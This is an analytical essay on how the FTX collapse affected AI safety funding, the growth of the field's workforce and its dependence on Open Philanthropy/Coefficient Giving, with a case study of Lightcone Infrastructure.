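People who think the field recovered quickly can point to Open Philanthropy's funding. Karnofsky (2023) lifted its pause on 30 January, less than three months after it began, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for individual Future Fund grantees who needed to change their career plans. Its total giving kept growing, to more than $750 million a year across all causes.

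New sources of money also appeared. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over two years for AI safety research, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. A group of AI companies announced a $10 million fund that October, and OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants in December. These came to $40 million, more than the Future Fund had awarded to AI safety. The British government also promised £100 million for its taskforce. By 2025 a single research organisation, FAR.AI, could raise as much as the Future Fund had given the whole field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and SFF.

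An independent researcher who had lost a Future Fund grant in November 2022 could not rely on the announced funding for income in 2023. The companies' joint fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, and the National Science Foundation's grants were open only to universities and other US nonprofits.

The stronger reply is that matching the 2022 level would not be enough, because the number of good projects kept rising. Berger's estimate of 50% growth a year implies that the field needed about $267 million in 2024 to fund the same share of good projects as in 2022. The grant count puts actual funding at $111 million, or 42% of that. At 25% growth a year, the field would have needed $186 million, and the $111 million would have covered 60% of it.

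Direct evidence on applicants is thinner and mixed. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. Two rounds in 2021 had accepted 19% and 54%, so there is no obvious sign that grants became harder to get, although about two thirds of the later period came before the collapse. A 2023 summer programme for new researchers, now called MATS, accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants. It cost less than $1 million and probably lacked mentors more than money.

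Open Philanthropy's own explanation for the slow years also has little to do with a shortage of money. It admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety work more productive, and that it was "playing catch-up". Berger, the CEO, adds in his letter that until early 2025 the main bottleneck in technical safety had been a lack of useful lines of research. If he is right, another $64 million a year would have bought less in 2023 than the same sum did in 2025.

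That weakens the case that FTX caused the lag but doesn't eliminate it. A solvent Future Fund would have had its own staff and regrantors, and some of them might have seen the opportunity earlier. One new fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, did see it earlier. A former investment manager founded it in 2023, and it began making technical safety grants before Open Philanthropy expanded. Open Philanthropy later said it was glad the fund had done so. The fund has raised a little over $30 million in three years, about as much as the Future Fund awarded to AI safety in six months.

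Later money is also an imperfect substitute for earlier money. Coefficient Giving defends its current haste by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. By the same reasoning, a surplus in 2026 can't make up for the three years lost by projects that FTX's money would have started in 2023. MATS began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant and five fellows in its first cohort, and now trains around 100 people at a time. Nobody knows how many of the lost projects would have grown like that, and most small projects don't.

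The recovery was slowest for small grants to individuals, which were a large part of the Future Fund regrantors' work. The LTFF gave around $5–6 million a year up to 2024, but its public database lists only $1.2 million for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. By then BlueDot had taken over much of this work. It had made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million by November, nearly all of them in 2026. Even so, one small grant round that closed in July 2026 drew 581 applications for the $1 million available. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33 projects.

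## Did the field grow more slowly than it would have?

By the best available estimates, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The field nearly tripled in three years, so it did not stall for long. It could still have lost several months in 2023, when many independent researchers had lost their grants and most of the new money had not yet arrived.

### Two headcounts

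The same researcher made both estimates. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) appeared about two months before FTX failed, and an update followed in September 2025. Both estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Non-technical work includes governance, policy and advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth a year |
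|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For the update, the researcher used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. Many of the numbers are guesses, especially for companies and university centres where only some people work on safety. The lists name 70 technical organisations, a few of which have closed, and 45 non-technical ones. They add up to 620 active technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, and later corrections changed both totals only slightly.

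The researcher also reconstructed the field's size in each year since 2010 and fitted curves to the results. On these curves, the number of technical organisations grew by about 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by about 21%. A straight line fits the non-technical totals well, although growth picked up around 2023.

People at the listed organisations reported both undercounts and overcounts. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, counted about 18 technical FTEs there rather than 10, and added that many academics study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 FTEs belonged in the count.

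### Why a slowdown in 2023 would be hard to see

The reconstructed totals show no dip in 2023, but slower hiring could not have produced one, because the researcher assumed that every organisation had its 2025 headcount from the year it began. Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in the 2025 list, so the reconstruction also gives it 30 in 2010. If every existing organisation had frozen hiring throughout 2023 and still reached the same size by 2025, the totals would be the same.

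Only new organisations and closures can change the reconstructed totals, and the technical list shows a small dip in new organisations. Leaving out a duplicate entry, 14 began in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The timing fits a loss of start-up money after FTX, but if two of the 2022 groups had started a few months later, 2022 and 2023 would have had 12 each. The non-technical list has no dip, with four organisations from 2022, seven from 2023 and eleven from 2024. Closed organisations are also harder to find than active ones. The technical list includes only three closures, all in 2024, so any groups that closed in the months after the bankruptcy are probably missing.

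The two headcounts don't match well enough to measure growth between them, either. The 2022 headcount gave a range of 99 to 558 for technical researchers. It included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, trainees and students who wrote for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. The update has no such category, so its 2025 total would be the same even if half of these people had left the field, and they were among those most exposed to the loss of Future Fund grants. The comparison may also overstate growth, because more than 100 of the technical FTEs in 2025 belong to groups that already existed in 2022 but weren't listed separately in the first count. For example, Stanford's Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, dates from 2018.

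The earlier trend is little help in judging whether the collapse slowed the field's growth. In the 2022 headcount, the number of technical researchers was growing by an estimated 28% a year. At that rate, 300 people would have become about 630 by 2025, slightly more than the estimated 600. But the curve used to get that rate was below the headcount, and it gives only 484 for 2025. The 2025 estimate is therefore slightly below the old trend when measured from the headcount, and well above it when measured from the curve. The growth rate of roughly 60% a year since 2016 is no better as a baseline, because it comes from joining separate counts.

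The drop in fitted growth from 28% to 21% also isn't evidence of a slowdown. The earlier model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, which made the early years smaller and the curve steeper. There is no usable count from between the two dates. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* gives a figure of about 580 for early 2024, but it comes from applying 28% growth to the 2022 total.

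### Papers at machine-learning conferences

A 2026 count of research papers avoids having to reconstruct past years, because conferences date every paper. Its compilers used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, which it separated from related subjects such as fairness and reliability.

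| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

Papers take months to write and review, so the 2024 figure probably better reflects work done in the year after the collapse. It was nearly four times the 2023 figure. The share rose too, so larger conferences don't explain the increase.

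Most of this growth came from outside the part of the field that had depended on philanthropists. The compilers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements and found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only about 600 papers, including 150 of the 954 from 2026. A university lab that started studying language models in 2023 adds to the total regardless of what happened to independent researchers. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and the compilers didn't score papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk. The figures rule out a slump in academic safety research, but FTX's former grantees could have published less without changing the totals much.

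### What a lost year would cost

If AI safety work has a deadline, the timing of the field's growth matters more than the total. Marius Hobbhahn argued this in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after starting Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. He supposed that making AI safe might need as many people as the Manhattan Project (130,000) or the Apollo space programme (400,000), roughly a thousand times the size of the field in 2023. If transformative AI arrived in about 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years. At 21% a year, growing tenfold takes about twelve years.

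Hobbhahn also wanted much of the growth to come early, because people need time to build expertise and some research takes years to produce results. He calls this part of his case fairly speculative, and it relies heavily on the comparison with Apollo. But a delay can do harm even if a few thousand people would be enough, because the researchers who start first go on to train the others.

Suppose the field had 300 technical FTEs at the end of 2022 and would have grown by 21% a year without the collapse. Suppose also that the collapse stopped growth for one year, after which it resumed at the old rate.

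| End of year | Without the standstill | With the standstill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 2023 | 363 | 300 | 63 |
| 2024 | 439 | 363 | 76 |
| 2025 | 531 | 439 | 92 |
| 2026 | 643 | 531 | 112 |

If the field stays a year behind while growing 21% a year, it remains about 17% smaller than it would have been. The gap in headcount keeps widening, and by 2026 the lost research comes to roughly 340 person-years in total. To close the gap by the end of 2026, the field would have to grow 29% a year for three years instead of 21%. That isn't implausible after ChatGPT, but the headcounts are too rough to show either the loss or the recovery.

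The field's growth did not stop entirely, since companies and universities kept hiring and other donors kept giving. If the collapse halved growth for a year, the field would be about 9% smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been.

### Money, grantmakers or managers?

The loss of the Future Fund slowed growth only to the extent that money limited it. At its 2022 pace, the fund would have awarded about $64 million a year to AI safety. Hobbhahn suggested giving new research groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for their first year, including computing and office costs. At those rates, that money could have supported between 210 and 640 people. The upper figure is twice the number of people in the whole technical field in 2022. The field could hardly have absorbed so many at once, because someone has to assess the proposals and supervise the newcomers.

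There is good evidence that money was short for small projects. In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that for years grantmakers had more money than good projects, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. He was relaying what grantmakers had told him, but figures from two funders fit his account. Lightspeed Grants, a new scheme in 2023, planned to give out $5 million and received requests for about $150 million. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and estimated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new bar. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million left, about a month's spending, though part of the shortfall came from a plan to rely less on Open Philanthropy.

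Some people in the field had not noticed a shortage of money. In August 2023, *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* described six months of asking people whether to donate or do research. None of them had called money a major bottleneck, which surprised the writer, who had expected a funding shortage after FTX collapsed.

Separating large grants from small ones helps explain the disagreement. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 and the LTFF made 135, but Open Philanthropy's average grant was worth more than thirty times as much. A small grant can take nearly as long to assess as a large one. Some Open Philanthropy staff said in 2023 that they had too few qualified people to hand out the money fast enough. One reader of Wentworth's post objected that a funder raises its bar when it is short of money. Open Philanthropy could have been short of both staff and money,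 because it was trying to make its capital last for decades.

The FTX collapse was partly responsible for the shortage of grantmakers. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Ajeya Cotra writes that she started making grants for Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2022 and was soon working full time on applicants who had lost Future Fund money. This work lasted until about late January 2023, and she began hiring only afterwards. In September she was still the only person there whose main job was funding technical research projects, and she had put off open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with them. The collapse therefore took up about three months of her time when she was the largest funder's only specialist, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy had only one.

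Better evidence about mentors and managers comes from later years. MATS interviewed 31 people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, while those approaching twenty needed people who could manage researchers and projects. Many teams had more experiments than their staff could run, but could not supervise enough new staff. MATS Research held another 23 interviews in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior people held organisations back even when they had funding. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls research management a substantial bottleneck.

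If supervisors were already the main limit in 2023, more money would have added few researchers that year. Hobbhahn estimated that between two and twenty times as many people could contribute as there were places for them. In response to the objection that the real shortage was of mentors, he argued that fairly junior people could learn to mentor if new organisations gave them the chance, and that many capable mentors worked at large companies where they did little mentoring. That makes the shortage partly a result of earlier funding. Someone who got a first research job in 2023 could have been supervising others by 2025, so a lack of small grants in 2023 may have contributed to the lack of managers in 2025. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

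A lack of money probably limited growth most for independent researchers and new groups, the main recipients of grants from the Future Fund's regrantors. When the fund closed, the field lost both this funding and the regrantors' help in assessing small projects.

### Would a second funder have moved sooner?

The largest avoidable delay may have been at Open Philanthropy. Berger reports that the organization committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do. He calls that rate of spending "too slow" in retrospect. He attributes it mainly to Open Philanthropy's trouble making senior hires, including a failed search for someone to lead its technical grantmaking, and to its disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He does not give a lack of money as a main reason.

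A surviving Future Fund would not have had to wait for Open Philanthropy to hire a specialist, and it might have moved sooner, as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did with much less money. But its outlook was not that independent of Open Philanthropy's. Its head had come from there, and only one of the large grants its staff chose in 2022 was for AI. It would also have needed technical grantmakers from the same small pool, and the field was still short of them in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Favaloro, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2024, agreed that too little grantmaking capacity had held Open Philanthropy back, but said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

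The shortage of projects ready for funding is weaker evidence against the value of a second funder than it seems, because projects become ready when someone pays a few people to try an idea for six months. Open Philanthropy was wary of doing this. In 2023 it set a higher bar for people who wanted to start an organisation than for people who wanted a training grant, partly because new organisations with inexperienced founders had often run into complications. A second funder as willing to take risks as the Future Fund would probably have started more groups that year, and some would have failed. It would have been much less likely to fill the whole gap in large technical grants.

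### The people who came anyway

ChatGPT may have brought in more people than the lost grants would have paid for. The timing of the rise in conference papers fits this, and Coefficient Giving credits AI progress with a significant increase in the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has 50 technical FTEs in the 2025 headcount. That is more than half of the 92 FTEs the field would have been missing by then if it had stopped growing for a full year.

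This rebuts the claim that the field shrank or stopped growing, but it doesn't show that the collapse did no harm. Without the collapse, the field would have had both the newcomers and the grants. The newcomers also made each missing place matter more, because there were already more capable applicants than jobs or training places when they arrived. Hobbhahn wrote that many experienced people at technology companies would move to a safety organisation but would not risk independent research. Some of those turned away in 2023 presumably found a place later, while others stayed in ordinary software jobs or went to work on making AI more capable.

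## Did the collapse leave the field dependent on one funder?

AI safety depended on one main funder, Open Philanthropy, both before and after FTX collapsed. By rough estimates, Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money from the field's major funders in 2021, half in 2022, when FTX's Future Fund was active, 58% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. The collapse ended a short period in which the field had two large funders. The effect of losing one of them became clearer in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's main donor stopped funding several kinds of work, including some that FTX had also funded.

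### Funder shares since 2021

Open Philanthropy's shares for 2021 and 2022 are estimates, made by subtracting other funders' grants from the total. Jaan Tallinn gave $22 million across all causes in 2021. If all of it went to AI safety and the LTFF added $5–6 million, about $63 million of that year's $91 million remains, most of it presumably from Open Philanthropy. The same subtraction for 2022, with the Future Fund's $32 million also removed, leaves about $58 million of $119 million. These estimates are too low if Tallinn gave much to other causes, and too high if smaller donors supplied part of the remainder.

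| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 70% | Tallinn, up to 24% |
| 2022 | about 50% | Future Fund, 27% |
| 2023 | 58% | SFF, 38% |
| 2024 | 57%, or 78% by its own wider total | SFF, 12% or less |
| 2025 | 72% | Longview Philanthropy, about 11% |
| 2026, expected | 54% | Longview Philanthropy, about 19% |

The Future Fund looks more important if we count only the months when it made grants. It awarded its $32 million in about half a year. At $58 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have awarded $29 million in the same time, so for a few months the field had two funders of roughly equal size.

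The assumptions in *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* lead to a similar result for longtermist causes as a whole. If other donors gave a fifth as much as Open Philanthropy, its share of funding before FTX was 83%. The Future Fund's announced minimum of $100 million would have cut that share to 59%, and $1 billion a year would have cut it to 16%. People who expected $1 billion a year thought the field would soon stop depending on Open Philanthropy.

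The higher figure for 2024 is probably too high, because it counts Open Philanthropy's grants using that funder's own broad definition of AI safety and everyone else's using a narrower one. Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) that more than half of philanthropic money for the field came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had just helped recommend grants for SFF. His estimate excludes government and company funding and is consistent with either figure for 2024.

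The last two rows use Manifund's funder bulletin, which lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving out of $566 million for 2025, and about $1 billion out of $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Longview, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, has the next largest entry in both years. Some entries overlap. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. Tracing such money to its source would raise Moskovitz's share slightly, but Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money, which lowers it.

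The table also omits Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, which would increase its share, and private gifts that never passed through a listed funder, which would reduce it. The figure for 2025 is fairly stable, falling only to 69% if Coefficient Giving's own total replaces Manifund's count of its public grants. The figure for 2026 is much less certain. Manifund's estimate for Longview is double what Longview appeared to have moved in the first half of the year, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from $130 million in announced grants. If neither gave anything more in 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 64%.

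### What dependence does to grantees

A funder that supplies 57% of a field's money can supply a much larger share of an individual organisation's budget. Todd wrote that groups Good Ventures was willing to support often got 80% of their funding from it. If a donor that pays for 80% of a budget leaves, the remaining donors have to give five times as much to keep the organisation the same size, compared with twice as much if the departing donor had paid for half.

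Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, said in July 2026 that one programme officer, making a hard judgement with limited information, can in effect decide whether an organisation survives. He said grantees know this and plan accordingly, and that he has been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is only one person's experience, but better evidence would be hard to find, because a group that drops a plan for fear the funder would dislike it never submits an application that someone could count.

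A dominant funder's mistakes also have larger effects. Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which moved earlier, had far too little money to make up for it. A second funder of similar size might have been just as slow, but it would have given the field another chance of someone noticing the mistake.

The other problems Lewars lists are more about size and reputation. The same organisation has to assess grants of $100 million and $100,000, which need different amounts of checking and different deadlines. Good grantmakers may not want to work in a field where one employer decides what is worth funding. A scandal at the main funder would also damage everyone it supports. Lewars points out that FTX did great damage even though it provided a fairly small share of the wider movement's funding.

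### Are two large funders better than one twice the size?

Lewars would rather have two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big, though the total amount of money would be the same. He compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer.

The comparison to monopsony is imperfect because a monopsonist does harm mainly by holding down prices, and a charitable funder has little to gain from underpaying its grantees. Lewars worries mostly about the risk of error. But a grantee with only one possible funder, like a seller with only one possible buyer, cannot easily refuse the terms.

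Lewars also proposes a test: a field is too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder after its main funder leaves. The number of funders matters little under this test, because twenty donors offer no protection if nineteen are too small to replace the largest. He believes that many of Coefficient Giving's grantees fail the test, but he doesn't count them. He adds that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. In 2025 it gave at least ten times as much as most other funders, but not Longview. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would each give at least a quarter as much as Coefficient Giving in 2026, according to Manifund's forecasts.

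The test requires the other funder to be acceptable as well as able to pay. A group that investigates OpenAI might not want most of its money from a foundation whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and the foundation might not want to fund it. So even if Coefficient Giving's share of funding falls, some of its grantees could find it harder to replace than the lower share suggests.

Lewars acknowledges several objections. New funders would compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers and might hire them from Coefficient Giving. If they all recruited from the same circles, they might also share its opinions. Their grants would probably be worse at first, they would duplicate some administrative work, and two of them could accidentally fund the same project. He thinks a safer system later is worth these drawbacks, and that funders could recruit from outside effective altruism.

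The objection he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether something happens. Suppose a project is harmful and each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. With one funder, the project has a 10% chance of being funded. If funders judge independently, that chance rises to 41% with five funders (1 − 0.9⁵) and 79% with fifteen. This matters in AI safety because a well-meant project could speed up dangerous research or discredit a policy.

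More funders also make it less likely that a good project goes unfunded. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, two independent funders will both reject it 9% of the time, and five will all reject it about 0.2% of the time. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large new funders and suggests that they share information before making risky grants. That would reduce the danger of funding harmful projects, but it would also make the funders' judgements less independent, and that independence is the main reason for having several. A sensible compromise would be for funders to consult each other about projects that might do harm and decide separately about the rest.

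Part of Lewars's case relies on donations expected from new wealth at AI companies. He argues that Coefficient Giving, which gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, could not grow fast enough to spend them well. Someone who doubts the donations will arrive has less reason to build new institutions for them. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit from his own advice, because he advises donors and runs a small global health fund.

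### Good Ventures withdraws

The best test of the field's dependence came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, for the time being, would not normally enter new ones. The cuts amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If grants totaled $750 million a year, 5% would be about $38 million, spread over all the causes it supported, including animal welfare.

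Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It expected to keep increasing its giving in most areas. Alexander Berger, who was running Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees and called the field's heavy reliance on one donor a structural risk. He also expected stricter standards for other grants that would take up Good Ventures' limited time.

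Neither of them published a full list of the areas. Berger mentioned research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have morally important interests. Todd later listed the work he thought had lost support: many right-leaning think tanks, digital minds and other questions about what should happen after AI systems are made safe, outreach to school pupils, and the rationality community. That community grew up around online discussion of how to reason well and was one of the first to worry about advanced AI. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

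The field-wide figures were misleading for groups on this list, which Todd guessed could apply for only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in AI safety. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the SFF round he had just worked on. SFF responded by allocating more than $19 million instead of the planned $5–15 million, and still left gaps that Todd thought worth filling. He was trying to persuade donors to fill them, so he had a reason to stress how worthwhile this was, but he had also just compared the applications.

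### Lightcone's three funders

The effects are easiest to trace at Lightcone Infrastructure because its head, Oliver Habryka, published its finances in unusual detail. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the rationality community's main website, and the Alignment Forum. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California, which it bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Lightcone's three main funders had been the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF.

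FTX's failure ended the Future Fund and then reduced what Lightcone could get from SFF. The bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone, which returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on lawyers. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided $1.7 million for the settlement, largely as an advance. In return, Tallinn would withhold half of what SFF's later rounds recommended for Lightcone, up to a total of $1.29 million.

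Lightcone had also taken on costs based on FTX-era expectations. Habryka says FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but encouraged him to expand aggressively, so he had not planned for the campus to break even. By 2024 it was earning more than he had expected, but it still owed $1 million a year in mortgage interest.

Open Philanthropy had started to withdraw from Lightcone Infrastructure before Good Ventures' announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records a grant of $4.5 million over two years, awarded in September 2022. A later page with the same title (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, about a third less. Most of the later grant was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. The 2024 decision then ruled out further Good Ventures money for LessWrong too.

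By late 2024, Habryka estimated that two thirds of Lightcone's funding sources from 2022 had gone and that half of the remaining third was going towards the settlement, leaving a sixth. Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from about $8 million to $3 million. Staff took pay cuts averaging about half for six to eight months, and Habryka gave up his whole salary. The organisation had around $200,000 in the bank when it asked the public for $3 million, a third of it for a postponed interest payment.

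Other donors stepped in, but none replaced Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave Lightcone $1 million each. The public appeal then raised at least $1.6 million, much of it from LessWrong's readers. A year later, in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) asked for about $2 million more to get through 2026. Lightcone survived at less than half its former size and, unlike most grantees, had a popular website on which to ask for money.

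Good Ventures seems to have stopped supporting Lightcone for reasons other than a judgment by Open Philanthropy's staff that LessWrong was ineffective. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone commented on its 2024 appeal that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field. The grantmaker added that Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue its support. Lightcone also published results from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy considered several other things besides this estimate, and Lightcone had an obvious reason to publish it. The case for the rest of Lightcone's work is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had already chosen to stop funding most of it in 2023.

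### Was it caution after FTX?

If FTX's disgrace made Good Ventures afraid of controversial grants, the collapse would be responsible for much of what happened to Lightcone in 2024. Pollock makes this connection in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, but says he is guessing. Many people in the field seem to have made the same guess.

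Good Ventures' leaders explained that they had added many new areas in a couple of years, found that each took significant time and energy, and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. They didn't mention FTX, and Berger didn't cite it as a cause in his comments on the announcement.

Answering questions on the EA Forum, Moskovitz denied that the decision was only about public relations. He said his attention, capacity for stress and political influence were more limited than his money. He felt responsible for everything he funded, including events that gave a platform to people he loathed, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it by default. Some of his examples had nothing to do with FTX. In one, people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because a group that received a 2019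 grant for unrelated work backed the man years later.

He did mention FTX in two other answers. In one, he said that a second large foundation had not protected his reputation, since outsiders now saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. In the other, he said that when the Future Fund arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening". He had hoped more funders would follow, but after the fund disappeared he no longer believed they would, and he became fixated again on the lack of them.

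These answers support a modest version of the claim: the collapse made Moskovitz feel more alone as a funder and linked his name to a fraud, and both probably made unpopular grants harder for him to bear. They don't establish that he would have kept the grants without the collapse. He traced the problem to an "expansionary mindset" in which each new area brought more work he wasn't sure about. Fear of bad publicity alone also doesn't explain very well which areas lost support. As one forum member pointed out, journalists had mostly attacked work that Good Ventures kept funding, such as work on catastrophic AI risk, while few had written about shrimp welfare, which it stopped supporting.

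The announcement also came 19 months after the bankruptcy. A donor reacting mainly to the scandal would probably have acted sooner, although the 2023 exit grant to Lightcone might have been an early sign.

Whatever caused Good Ventures to withdraw, the collapse made the withdrawal more damaging. If FTX had remained solvent, groups that lost Good Ventures funding could have applied to a second large funder interested in unusual projects, and Lightcone would have had no settlement to repay. If FTX had shrunk without fraud (counterfactual C), the second funder would still have been missing or much smaller, but Lightcone would have kept all its SFF money and its head would not have spent most of a year on a legal defence.

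### A brief exception

The strongest reason not to blame FTX for the field's dependence on one funder is that Open Philanthropy was already dominant in 2021. If its share was about 70% then, its 57–58% share in the grant count for 2023 and 2024 means that the field was no more concentrated after the collapse than before the Future Fund existed. The estimates are too rough to trust a drop of 12 or 13 percentage points, but they show no sign of a large increase. The field's dependence after the collapse seems to be about what it would have been if the Future Fund had never opened (counterfactual B).

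The rise in Coefficient Giving's share to 72% in 2025 has little to do with FTX. Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on AI safety that year, mostly because it had come to see the work as more urgent and productive. That is a much better reason for concentration than the loss of another donor, but it still left grantees more exposed to Coefficient Giving's decisions. The expected fall to 54% in 2026 also has causes other than FTX, chiefly donations advised by Longview and the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation.

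Some of the field's dependence came from choices people made before FTX failed. While money looked plentiful, many effective altruists discouraged each other from earning to give. One forum member who had discouraged it said in 2024 that they regretted doing so, and that their view had changed sharply after 2022. Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging him from building grantmaking systems for other donors, including the one that SFF uses. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. Another commenter questioned whether funding these systems would have brought in any independent donors, since Tallinn was already giving through SFF.

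The field had a second large funder only briefly, but losing it may still have mattered. The Future Fund could have lasted for years, and Open Philanthropy expected it to when planning its own giving. Its closure also left grantees with commitments they had made because two funders seemed available. An organisation that had expanded in 2022 was worse off in 2024 than one that had stayed small, even if Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money was no higher than in 2021.

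### Asking for more funders

On 1 October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its withdrawal. Berger wrote that it was open to supporting work on digital minds again, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, which it would consider case by case. He did not consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could by then send much of that work to other donors. He did not mention the rationality community. In 2026 Moskovitz became one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that Habryka announced, although funding its grants is different from paying for LessWrong.

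The next day, Open Philanthropy published an appeal for more AI safety funders, which now appears under Coefficient Giving's name. It acknowledged that one donor supplied a large share of the money and that other people could correct its blind spots. It also gave reasons why another donor's dollar might do more good than one from Good Ventures. Good Ventures won't fund some projects, and policy groups may need donors from their own country or political side. Many of the best grantees also want less than half their money to come from any one source, so an extra dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures.

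For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. The article doesn't include the calculations. The range overlaps with Todd's estimate that excluded groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, but both are judgements by people who were trying to attract donors. If the claim is even roughly right, dependence on one main donor held up projects that Open Philanthropy's own staff thought were at least twice as cost-effective as some funded ones, either because the donor wouldn't pay for them or because the grantee already had too much of his money.

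At that point its partnerships team was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. New donors make grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but they do less to correct mistakes in judgement if they all take advice from the same staff. In 2024 Habryka had argued that a large new donor should set up a separate organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would find it hard to ignore Moskovitz's wishes even when spending someone else's money. Moskovitz replied that his influence came from the absence of other donors, and that he would be happy to leave the board. Coefficient Giving addressed part of the problem in its article by welcoming advisers independent of it, and it named Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as alternatives for donors.

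## Did it push work toward policy and the frontier AI companies?

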